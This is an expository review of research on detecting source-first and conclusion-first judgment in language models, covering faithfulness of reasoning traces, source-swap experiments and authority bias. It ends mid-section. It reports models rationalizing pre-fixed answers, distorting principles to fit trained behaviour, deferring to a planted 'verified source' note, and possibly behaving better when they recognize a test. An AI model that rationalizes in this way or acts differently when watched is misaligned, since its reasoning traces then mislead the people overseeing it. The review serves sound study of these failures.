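# Using Reasoning Traces to Detect Conclusion-First and Source-First Judgment in Language Models

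## What it means to judge the source or the conclusion first

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. For example, a model asked whether a news report is true may first discuss who published it, what it claims and what other evidence bears on it, and then give its verdict. The verdict is the final judgment, such as true or false, credible or not, A or B.

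A model may settle on "true" as soon as it processes the publisher's name, then write three paragraphs that lead to that verdict. The verdict coming after the evidence in a trace therefore doesn't show that the evidence produced it. People do this too, and psychologists and philosophers had names for several versions of it long before language models existed.

Words like "judge" and "decide" need some care when applied to a program. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) uses such terms to describe how AI systems respond and evaluate, without taking a position on whether the systems have mental states. A model can prejudge in this sense whether or not it has them.

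### Looking past the text

While a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer of computation to the next. Activations carry information that people cannot read directly, and researchers have two main tools for extracting it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at a fixed moment, label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave, and train the classifier to predict that label. If the probe succeeds on activations from before the first word of the trace, information about the answer already existed at that point, but the model may not have used it. Steering helps researchers check whether it did. They add a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs and see whether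 the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) combines the two methods to study answers that models settle on early, and *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applies probes before and after the trace.

### Conclusion first, source first, and their neighbours

Conclusion-first judgment means reaching a verdict before examining the evidence, whatever the cause. The cause could be a hint in the question, a habit from training, or an option being listed first.

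Source-first judgment is narrower. A source cue (any part of the prompt that identifies who made or published the claim) settles the verdict, and the evidence then has little effect. Both conditions must hold, so a model that forms a first impression from a byline and later drops it has not judged source-first.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test set for reasoning traces, defines post-hoc reasoning as steps "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer", in place of the process that really led to it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* calls an answer determined before the trace a pre-committed answer. A model could judge conclusion-first without post-hoc rationalization if it committed early and said so in the trace ("this looks false; here is a check"). *FaithCoT-Bench* separates post-hoc reasoning from spurious reasoning chains, whose steps look coherent but have no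 real causal connection to the question or the answer. Such a chain is weak evidence of prejudgment, because the model may have produced filler without having fixed on an answer first.

The concept of motivated reasoning comes from psychology. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Directional goals bias the search for evidence. Someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, builds a theory of why their personality suits study, and doesn't notice that they could have drawn on the same memory to argue the opposite. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she borrows. She also argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification that would persuade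 a dispassionate observer, and that strong contrary arguments often prevent this. Motivated reasoning therefore differs from rationalizing a fixed answer, because the person can still end up rejecting the conclusion they favoured.

The term "directional goal" fits fairly well for the language model in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025). Howe and Carroll rewarded the model during training for one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite, and found traces in which it distorted the principles to fit the trained behaviour. It is less clear whether the term fits a model influenced by source cues. Kunda describes a rival "cold" account of the findings in her field, in which people draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions plausible, without any wish to reach them. Some theorists thought the two accounts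 could not be told apart, at least in research on how people explain behaviour, because either could be fitted to any study. A model that has processed many accurate reports from one news agency may likewise rate the next one highly because of what it has learned, without any directional goal, and it may be reasonable to do so.

Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what caused the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness has several valid definitions, and Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that different measures give different results on the same data. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

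Faithfulness and good reasoning can each occur without the other. Howe and Carroll point out that a trace could perfectly record a reasoning process and still mislead its reader, because the process was itself motivated. For example, a trace might read, "This agency is usually right, so let me look for problems with the data that contradict it." The trace may describe exactly what the model did, but that is still a poor way to treat the data. For the opposite case, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a test in which researchers plant a mistake in the model's working. A model that ignores the mistake and gives the right answer has perhaps done the better thing, but its trace is unfaithful because the answer does not follow from it.

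Much of the research uses planted material of this kind, and the findings transfer imperfectly to judgments of real sources. *Lie to Me* notes that earlier work distinguishes faithfulness about an inserted hint from faithfulness in unconstrained reasoning. A hint that "the answer is B" may also be an arbitrary label added by the experimenter, whereas a publisher's name on a news report is usually evidence.

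### Why the source deserves some weight

People cannot check most of what they learn. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people guard against misinformation with a set of mental mechanisms, some directed at the speaker and some at the content. Listeners judge whether the speaker is competent (has genuine information) and benevolent (means to share it). These judgments vary with topic and circumstance. In the paper's example, Joan knows a lot about Japanese prints and is usually worth believing about them, but a buyer should be warier if the print is hers to sell. Listeners judge the content by how it fits with what they already believe. In extreme cases, it doesn't matter who is speaking. A logical proof is believable even from a known liar, and "I am mute" is unbelievable when spoken by anyone.

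People can judge a speaker very early. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces, some after seeing them for a tenth of a second and some with no time limit. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.73. Evidently, people normally form an early impression of the source when they take in information.

It is less clear whether people also *accept* first and examine later. Daniel Gilbert's group showed participants invented definitions of Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and distracted some participants during the signal. As predicted, distraction led people to remember false statements as true, which suggests that people believe first and correct later. But when Hasson and colleagues used statements whose falsity would matter to the listener, such as "Patrick is a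 good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may work out what a message means and assess whether to trust it in parallel, in which case it would make little sense to ask which came first.

Loi argues that how an AI system should use the source of a claim depends on whether the claim can be checked. If a model has a complete proof, the author's name tells it nothing it couldn't learn by checking the proof. An institution's account of its own practices is testimony, so ignoring who gave it discards useful information. For example, a tobacco executive's admission of a health risk is more convincing than the same sentence from a stranger, provided the executive really said it and lost something by saying it. Many cases involve both, and there Loi would have a system judge the logic on its own and consider the source only for the premises that rest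 on trust. He also wants three questions kept separate: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and how likely it is that the source said this at all. His studies suggest that chat models sometimes give a single number for all three.

*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) proposes that people who check AI output scrutinize a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be, given the evidence they have. A reader can be well calibrated by that standard and still be wrong. The same is true of models, so whether a model's verdict on a report from a good newspaper is right or wrong doesn't show whether the model made a source-first judgment.

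### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call giving too much weight to a claim's origin the genetic fallacy, but definitions differ on what the error is. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook entry, defines it as discrediting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on the claim. A handbook chapter, also titled *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), emphasizes reaching a conclusion *solely* from origin.

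Reasoning from a belief's origin is often sound, though, and Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) explains when. If a reliable process produced a belief, such as seeing a cat on a mat from two metres away in daylight, the belief is probably true. It is much harder to argue that a belief is false because its origin is bad. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is a terrible way to form beliefs, but it is right about half the time, so coming from one does not make a belief false or even likely to be false. The argument works only if the process is *anti*-reliable, producing false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks such processes are rare.

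So if an outlet is careless, we can conclude that its report is weak evidence, but not that the report is false. Self-interest alone is also no reason to reject a finding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their own factories are within legal pollution limits. Suspicion is natural, but the studies may be sound.

A source-first verdict is a clear genetic fallacy when the model dismisses a checkable calculation because of who performed it, or treats a careless outlet as if it reliably printed falsehoods. Many cases of interest don't fit the textbook definition, because a news agency's record is relevant to whether its report is true. In these cases, the model errs in how much weight it gives the record. Some arithmetic helps make this clear.

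### A worked example

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, treat source and evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in light of new information. In its odds form, for a claim h and evidence e, it reads:

odds of h after e = odds of h before e × P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

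If a claim is as likely to be true as false, its odds are 1. A report from a respectable news agency multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 80%. Independent evidence against the claim then multiplies the odds by 1/10, leaving them at 0.4, a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. If the evidence comes first, the odds fall to 0.1 (about 9%) and the report then raises them to 0.4. The final probability is the same because the order of multiplication doesn't change the product.

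Another judge might also start from the agency but count the evidence as only 1/2. The odds are then 1 × 4 × 1/2 = 2, a probability of about 67%, which reverses the verdict even though the claim, agency and evidence are the same. Since the first calculation also named the source first and did no harm, the error here comes entirely from underweighting the evidence.

The two judges also respond differently when the inputs change. Swap the agency for a source that multiplies the odds by 1/4, or replace the evidence with equally strong evidence *for* the claim, and the probabilities come out like this:

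| | Source ×4, evidence ×1/10 | Source ×1/4, evidence ×1/10 | Source ×4, evidence ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who gives the evidence full weight | 29% | 2% | 98% |
| Source-first judge (evidence counts as 1/2 or 2) | 67% | 11% | 89% |

With a cut-off at 50%, the source-first judge's verdict flips with the source and ignores the evidence. The other judge's verdict does the reverse.

Someone who sincerely and correctly thought the evidence was weak, worth only a factor of 2 in either direction, would produce exactly the bottom row. The numbers therefore can't establish bias until one knows how much the evidence is worth. One way around this is to ask the same judge about the same evidence with no source named. If the evidence then takes the judge from 50% to 9%, the judge is treating it as multiplying the odds by about 1/10. If it takes the judge only from 80% to 67% when the agency is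 named, a factor of about 1/2, the judge is giving it less weight because of the name.

In special cases, it can be legitimate to let the source affect how much the evidence counts. Multiplying the factor for the source's report by the factor for the evidence assumes that the two are independent, given whether the claim is true. This assumption fails if the source supplied the evidence. For example, data should count for less once the reader learns that they came from a laboratory with a history of fabrication.

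What a source says also affects how reliable people think it is. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people lower their opinion of a source that makes a surprising claim. They set out a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by flipping a coin. The worked example fits this model if the agency is 60% likely to be reliable. It then reports a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, which gives the factor of 4. After the contrary evidence, the claim's probability is 29% and the agency's chance of being reliable has dropped from 60% to about 21%, so its next report should multiply the odds by only about 1.5. For the source-first judge, the agency's chance of being reliable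 drops only to 50%, and its next report still multiplies the odds by 3. By underweighting the contrary evidence, this judge trusts the agency too much and so gives its next report too much weight.

### Two traces on one claim

Suppose a prompt contains a national news agency's report that the Alder Street bridge stayed shut all day on 3 March, along with the city's traffic counts. Here are two invented traces.

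> The agency has a good record on transport stories, so I start out thinking the bridge probably did shut. But the city's counter logged 9,100 vehicles on it that day, about the same as on 2 and 4 March. The report is probably false, because an agency getting a date wrong is much easier to explain than a closed bridge carrying a normal day's traffic.

> The agency has a good record on transport stories and would have checked with the city. The counter logged 9,100 vehicles that day, but counters sometimes malfunction, so the count does not settle the matter. The claim is probably true.

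Both traces open with the source and discuss the evidence, so a reader can't use either feature to decide which one to flag. They differ in that the first covers how the agency and the counter could each be wrong, while the second covers only how the counter could be wrong.

That is suggestive, but counters do malfunction, and no single sentence of the second trace is unreasonable. It would help to know how the second model would have answered if the counter had logged no vehicles. If it still answers "probably true", and always does so for the same agency, the paragraph about the counter did not affect its answer.

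Without its mention of the agency, the second trace would read only, "Counters sometimes malfunction, and nothing else casts doubt on the report. Probably true." It would then look like a discussion of evidence, even though the agency's name might influence the verdict as much as before.

### Writing, deciding and influence

Much confusion about prejudgment comes from the word "first", which can refer to three different orders.

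The order of writing is the sequence in which source, evidence and verdict appear in the trace. It is easy to see but also easy to manipulate, since the prompt can dictate it. In their main experiments, Howe and Carroll told models to state what they thought the correct response was before working through the written principles, so an early answer reflected the instructions. They anticipate the objection that this looks like post-hoc reasoning, and reply that the whole response is one continuous generation and the model already has access to the principles when it writes its opening answer.

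That reply matters for the order of deciding, meaning when the verdict becomes fixed relative to the evidence. A language model processes its entire prompt before it writes the first word of the trace, so if the byline and the traffic counts are both in the prompt, a verdict fixed before the trace may already reflect the counts. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* notes earlier work suggesting that on some tasks models have the answer before they start writing. This would show that the trace did not produce the answer, but not that the byline did. If the evidence arrives midway, for example because the model looks up the traffic counts after it has begun to reason, then an answer already fixed at the start does precede the evidence.

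In people, at least, bias seems to depend a good deal on how they first take in the evidence. Kunda reports work by Philip Tetlock in which participants who expected to justify their beliefs to others showed less bias, but only if they were told before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgment, had no effect.

The order of causal influence ranks inputs by how much they change the verdict, regardless of when the judge considers them. Measuring it requires changing one input while holding the rest fixed. One method is a source swap, which means changing only the named source and comparing the verdicts. In the worked example, swapping the source changes the odds by a factor of 16 for both judges. Reversing the evidence changes them by a factor of 100 for the judge who gives it full weight, and by a factor of 4 for the source-first judge.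 The source therefore has more influence than the evidence only for the source-first judge, but either judge could have written a trace that begins with the agency's name.

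## How changing the named source changes the verdict

A source swap changes only the name attached to a claim. In the Alder Street bridge example, a model would be shown the same report and traffic counts twice, once attributed to the national news agency and once to an obscure blog. If the verdict changes from "probably true" to "probably false", the name made the difference, even if both traces contain reasoning only about the traffic counts. Any interpretation of a trace therefore needs to be checked against a swap.

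The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when one feature of the prompt changes. It depends on which verdicts researchers include. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a misleading source then changes 36 of those 80 answers. The flip rate is 45% if researchers divide by the 80 correct answers and 36% if they divide by all 100. Some models also give different answers to identical prompts, so a careful study repeats each prompt to measure how many flips happen by chance. When models give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers usually report the average change in the rating.

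### Telling reasonable trust from source-first judgment

If the verdict flips when the named source changes, the source influenced the verdict, but that influence may have been justified. To find out, researchers can vary both the source and the strength of the evidence, testing every combination.

Suppose two judges each assess many claims. Each claim comes from a source with a good or poor record, and its supporting evidence is either strong or too weak to change the odds. In the table, every claim starts at even odds, which are then multiplied by the factors from the earlier worked example. The factor for the source is 4 if its record is good and 1/4 if it is poor. The factor for strong evidence is 2 for the source-first judge and 10 for the other judge. Each judge accepts claims at a rate equal to the resulting probability.

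| | Good source, strong evidence | Good source, weak evidence | Poor source, strong evidence | Poor source, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who gives the evidence full weight | 98% | 80% | 71% | 20% |
| Source-first judge | 89% | 80% | 33% | 20% |

Swapping the source only on claims with weak evidence would lower acceptance from 80% to 20% for both judges, so the results wouldn't distinguish them. The drop shouldn't count against either judge, because the source was all they had to go on. The judges differ in how they respond to strong evidence, which raises acceptance of the poor source's claims by 51 points for the first judge and by 13 points for the second.

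The first judge still responds more to the source (about 43 points on average) than to the evidence (about 34), because the two sources differ by a factor of 16, while strong and weak evidence differ by a factor of only 10. The researcher chose both differences, so a source effect larger than the evidence effect doesn't prove source-first judgment. A very small evidence effect is a better sign of it, provided the evidence really was strong.

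### When only the source can decide

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 models two tables about an invented person, building or event and had them choose between the tables' conflicting values for one fact, such as a person's nationality. The evidence favored neither answer, because both values were equally plausible and the models had no stored knowledge of the fictional subjects. They first measured how likely each model was to choose each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or ordinary people and measured the change.

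The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. This preference is reasonable when nothing else separates the two answers, although a cautious judge might decline to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still put most of their probability on one of the two facts.

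The models' response to repetition is harder to defend. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models switched to it from the government agency's version, with an average shift of about 30 points, even though the same user had supplied both copies. Two different users with a table each produced a shift of about 34 points, while naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points. The models were evidently responding much more to the repeated text than to the number of users named as its source. A source swap that also repeats one side's claim could therefore make an effect of repetition look like an effect of the source.

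Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answers significantly favoured one kind of source although its behaviour had significantly favoured the other. A model's answers about sources in general therefore only imperfectly predict which source it will follow.

### A "verified source" against what the model knows

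In most practical cases, the model has other information to weigh against the source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) used trivia questions, where that information was the model's own knowledge. They gave eight models a question with two possible answers and asked for a reply in one short sentence. They then repeated the question with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but changed its answer to Saturn when the note was added.

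Kumar and Chopra counted flips only among questions that a model had answered correctly without the note. The flip rate was about 45% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, 63% for Gemma-4, 65% for GPT-OSS-20B, 83% for both OLMo models and 88% for Grok-4.20, but only 0.6% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Some of this deference could be reasonable if a model takes the word "verified" at face value. Gemma-4 answered 90% of the questions correctly without a note, so on a typical question the odds are 9 to 1 that its own answer is right. If a verified source is right 95% of the time, the odds for its answer are 19 to 1. Combining the two, and assuming that their errors are independent, favors the source's answer by about 2 to 1. The argument is much weaker for facts the model should be almost certain of, yet OLMo-3.1 changed Barack Obama's birth year from 1961 to 1959 and the number of human ribs from 24 to 22. The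 model also has no evidence beyond the note itself that the source was verified.

The note's wording also affected how often models flipped. In all five models that Kumar and Chopra tested for this, the hedged version ("One source suggests") produced the fewest flips and the verified version the most, though the wordings in between didn't always fall in order. Gemma-4's share of wrong answers rose from about 13% with the hedged note to about 67% with the verified one. The notes all named the same wrong answer, so the difference came from the phrasing. But the phrasing changes both how certain the claim sounds and how authoritative the source seems, and the comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

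Even slight changes in attribution can affect a model's judgment. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable a statement was before and after giving them one new piece of information. The information moved their estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the model and set-up. Introducing it with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups. Some reduction is reasonable because hearsay should count for less, but we can't tell whether the size of the reduction is reasonable, because the test materials specify only the direction in which each piece of information should move the estimate.

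### Separate directions for sources and users

Developers already train models to avoid sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. That training might also reduce deference to sources if deferring to a source were the same behaviour. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified-source note with a message in which the user claims to be a domain expert and is "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The source note raised Grok-4.20's share of wrong answers by about 80 percentage points, while the user's message raised it by about 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, the increases were 79 and 21 points. The two messages had almost equal effects on Qwen3.5-27B.

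Kumar and Chopra then looked for the difference inside the models. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with the source note, and subtracted the average for the same questions without it. The result is a list of numbers that captures how the note typically shifts the activations, called the source direction. They built a user direction in the same way from the user's message. To remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

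h′ = h − (h · v)v

If the direction carries the note's influence, removing the direction should make the model follow the note less often. The table gives the percentage-point change in wrong answers for the three models where the comparison was clearest.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source gives the wrong answer | When a user gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
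| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction cut compliance with sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. Compliance with users was less clearly tied to the user direction. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced it slightly more than removing the user direction did. Two other open models fit the pattern poorly. In OLMo-2, removing a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona reduced compliance with sources as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, the researchers found no direction that reliably controlled whether the model followed a source.

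The source and user directions are nearly parallel, so their different effects are surprising. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part encodes who it was. To test this, they isolated the difference between the two cues and shifted the activations on source prompts towards the user pattern, without changing the text. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance. A model that has learned to resist a mistaken user may therefore still follow a mistaken source, so researchers need to test for both.

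Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether a model could still benefit from a correct source after losing the source direction. Their flip rate doesn't measure this, since a model that ignored every source would get a perfect score.

### Mastheads against evidence

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, varied the source and the evidence together. They wrote news articles and showed screenshots of them to models that accept images, changing the masthead and asking, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They measured the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", so a positive number means the model leans towards "Yes".

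In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the masthead moved this measure from +6.32 for *The New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The order of the eight outlets closely followed their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on factual reporting, with a correlation of 0.88. The *Daily Mail* scored higher than its rating warranted.

For the crossed test, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, both with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The table gives the average measure for four reputable outlets and four tabloids. The percentages show how often the model would answer "Yes" if "Yes" and "No" were its only options.

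| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Tabloid | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

When the outlet and the article pointed in opposite directions, the model's answer followed the outlet, but the article still had an effect. Better sourcing raised the measure by about 3.2 for tabloids and 3.3 for reputable outlets, which multiplies the odds of "Yes" by roughly 26. Changing the outlet moved the measure 1.79 times as much. A judge who gives evidence its full weight can also produce a ratio above 1, as the invented table showed.

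The wording of the question is a bigger problem for the claim that the model deferred too much. The model was asked whether the *source* is credible, and an outlet's reputation is a large part of the correct answer. A model could reasonably rate the *National Enquirer* as untrustworthy and still rate the article in front of it as true.

Liao and Cao reply that the model could assess the sourcing but gave it too little weight. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, the model's answers depended on the article and barely on the outlet. When they told it to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the measure for a poorly sourced article in a reputable outlet fell from +1.58 to −6.67. This shows that the model could have relied on the article, but not that it should have done so when asked about the outlet.

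*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking about the facts themselves. In its scenarios, two sources disagree, and each has a record of how often its earlier reports proved correct. Zhang, Jiang and Lu swapped the two records and measured how far each model's choices moved. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 100 points, meaning that it always sided with the source with the better record. Claude Opus 4.7's moved by 33 points, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none. Yet when asked directly, all four models could identify the better record at least 98% of the time. So even when a trace correctly identifies the more reliable source, that reliability may not have affected the verdict.

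Zhang and colleagues also varied the evidence. Changing whether several reports rested on independent observations moved GPT-5.4 by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol by less than 1. Changing how clearly the evidence identified its subject moved GPT-6 Sol by only 5 points. These small shifts suggest that GPT-6 Sol judges source-first when the evidence is inconclusive. When the researchers added a trusted record that settled the disputed fact, it answered correctly every time. A test using only inconclusive evidence would have missed this limit on its reliance on the sources' records.

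### Sources that don't fit what they say

Unlike a source's record of accuracy, an author's nationality is usually irrelevant to whether a statement is true, so the effect of swapping nationalities is easier to interpret. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models from 2024 and early 2025 rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on contested topics. Each model rated every statement once with no author named and once under each of nine labels, such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

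In the blind condition, the models mostly agreed with the statements, with average ratings generally above 90%. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement also fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and about 3 for o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5-point fall was not statistically significant. DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that someone from China should be expected to support Beijing's position.

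Germani and Spitale describe this as an anti-Chinese bias in the ratings, but they doubt that it comes from hostility to Chinese people. They suggest that the models guess what an author from a given country would think and then judge the statement from that viewpoint. Grok 2 did something similar when it rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" but 0% from "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system. The prompt had asked whether the model agreed with the statement, but in both cases the model seems to have judged whether the statement suited its author.

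Loi tested this idea by pairing each source with each argument. If a model rates one organization higher than another regardless of the argument, the gap between their ratings should stay the same across texts, but it should vary if the ratings depend on how well the organization fits the argument. Loi used six short texts, with two opposing arguments each on American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy. He registered the plan in advance and collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialized evaluator, making each request separately.

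GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a conservative student organization. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.74 and 0.72. A fixed preference for College Republicans can't explain both results. Loi also found that the source's effect varied with the text for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but only very slightly for GPT-4o and the evaluator. He thinks a poor fit between organization and argument could plausibly explain the clearest cases, though the organizations also differ in fame, expertise and general credibility. The study had no blind condition, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

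### Labels that barely move models

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that labels swayed people but hardly affected models. In the study, 505 people rated how logical 32 news comments were on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Four groups each saw all the comments under one label: written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance or by AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same conditions.

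People gave the fallacious comments an average rating of 2.40 with no label and 3.35 when they were labeled as human-written. Their ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label, so a test that swapped labels only on sound comments would have missed the effect. The label had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. All three models rated fallacious comments lower than sound ones, and the label did not detectably change the size of that gap.

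Differences between the tasks could explain why this result seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's flip rates. A rater can judge a comment's logic from the text alone, without trusting anyone, whereas a trivia question includes no reasons for either answer. The verified-source note also specifies which answer to give, while "written by AI" doesn't indicate whether the comment is logical.

The choice of label probably also matters. In Germani and Spitale's study, attributing a statement to an unspecified AI model changed average agreement by less than 1 point from the blind condition, while attributing it to a Chinese author in the same task could change it by 24. Liao and Cao found that a famous journalist's byline had far less effect than the article's sourcing, even in models where the outlet's name had more effect. Models' verdicts may depend little on whether a person or a machine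 wrote something, but still depend on which organization or nationality is behind it.

Averages could also hide some effects in Nahar and colleagues' data. If a label raised the ratings of some comments and lowered those of others, as Loi's results suggest can happen, the changes would partly cancel out. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the labels have no effect.

### When the model may notice the test

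If a model recognizes a change of named source as a test, it may behave unusually well. Kumar and Chopra chose free-form answers over multiple choice partly for this reason. Loi's earlier, exploratory audit would have been easy to recognize as a test, because it usually showed a model the same argument seven times in one conversation under different names. In eight of its 26 runs the ratings never changed, and at the end of two of those runs the model wrote that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it.

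Loi says that the logs don't show why those ratings stayed flat. The source effect may have disappeared because the model noticed the test, or the source may have made little difference for those arguments. In another conversation of the same kind, the ratings varied by 0.40, and the model ended by stressing the importance of considering the source. A better test would run the same swap both openly and in separate requests, using the same models and texts.

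### How much the source should count

Loi objects to treating a flip rate of zero as a perfect score, because ignoring sources is itself a policy about what counts as evidence and would exclude cases like the tobacco executive's admission against self-interest. He would let a model give such admissions extra weight if it applies the same standard to every political side.

He also warns that speakers sometimes concede a weakness to seem honest. A model that rewards every concession would be easy to manipulate.

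The ratings in his audit followed no consistent rule when a source took a surprising position. Christian Lindner, a German politician known for opposing public debt, was an unlikely advocate of looser borrowing limits. When the argument for them carried his name, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the surprise as a sign of conviction and raised the argument's rating from 0.65 to 0.75. Saskia Esken, whose party favours public spending, was an equally unlikely defender of strict limits, but the model treated her position as an inconsistency and lowered that argument's rating from 0.65 to 0.60.

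Asking a model to rate both the source's credibility and the argument's strength under each name could show whether it keeps the two apart, as Loi wants. Replacing Esken's name with Lindner's could legitimately change the credibility rating, but the strength rating should not change.

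## Whether the trace admits the influence of the source

Suppose a source swap shows that the news agency's name changed a model's verdict on the Alder Street report. Most people who read that verdict will never run a swap and will have at best the trace, so it matters whether the trace mentions the agency and gives its reputation as a reason. The acknowledgement rate is the share of traces or explanations that mention a given cue.

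### Mentioning a source and relying on it

Researchers usually count acknowledgements by searching for words such as "professor", or by having a second model label each trace according to written instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) includes such instructions for prompts that contain an expert's opinion. Under these instructions, "The professor's suggestion points to B" counts as an acknowledgement, and "Based on the chemical properties, B is correct" does not. A phrase like "the given answer is B" gets the label "ambiguous", because the model seems to accept an outside answer without naming who gave it.

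The choice of method can change the result greatly. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used several methods to label 10,276 traces in which a hint had moved a model to a particular wrong answer. One method searched for word patterns and sent the traces without a match to a panel of three models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the first method counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging it and the second counted 53.9%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is complete), was 0.06.

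Most of the disputed traces mention the professor and then present the same answer as an independent conclusion. For example, a trace might note that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry and "also" arrive at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because it treats the chemistry as the real reason. However, the model that wrote the trace had given a different answer without the hint, so the "also" is probably misleading. The mention at least shows that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

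Model rankings also change with the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 models by the more generous count and seventh by the stricter one.

Human labels don't fully resolve whether a trace admits the influence of the source. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in traces, a labeling model agreed well with people on four kinds of reasoning behaviour, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.84. For acknowledgement of bias and one other label, the kappas were only 0.30 to 0.46.

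### Four cases

An acknowledgement rate means little without a test of whether the source changed the verdict, because if the agency's name had no effect, a trace that doesn't mention it omits nothing important.

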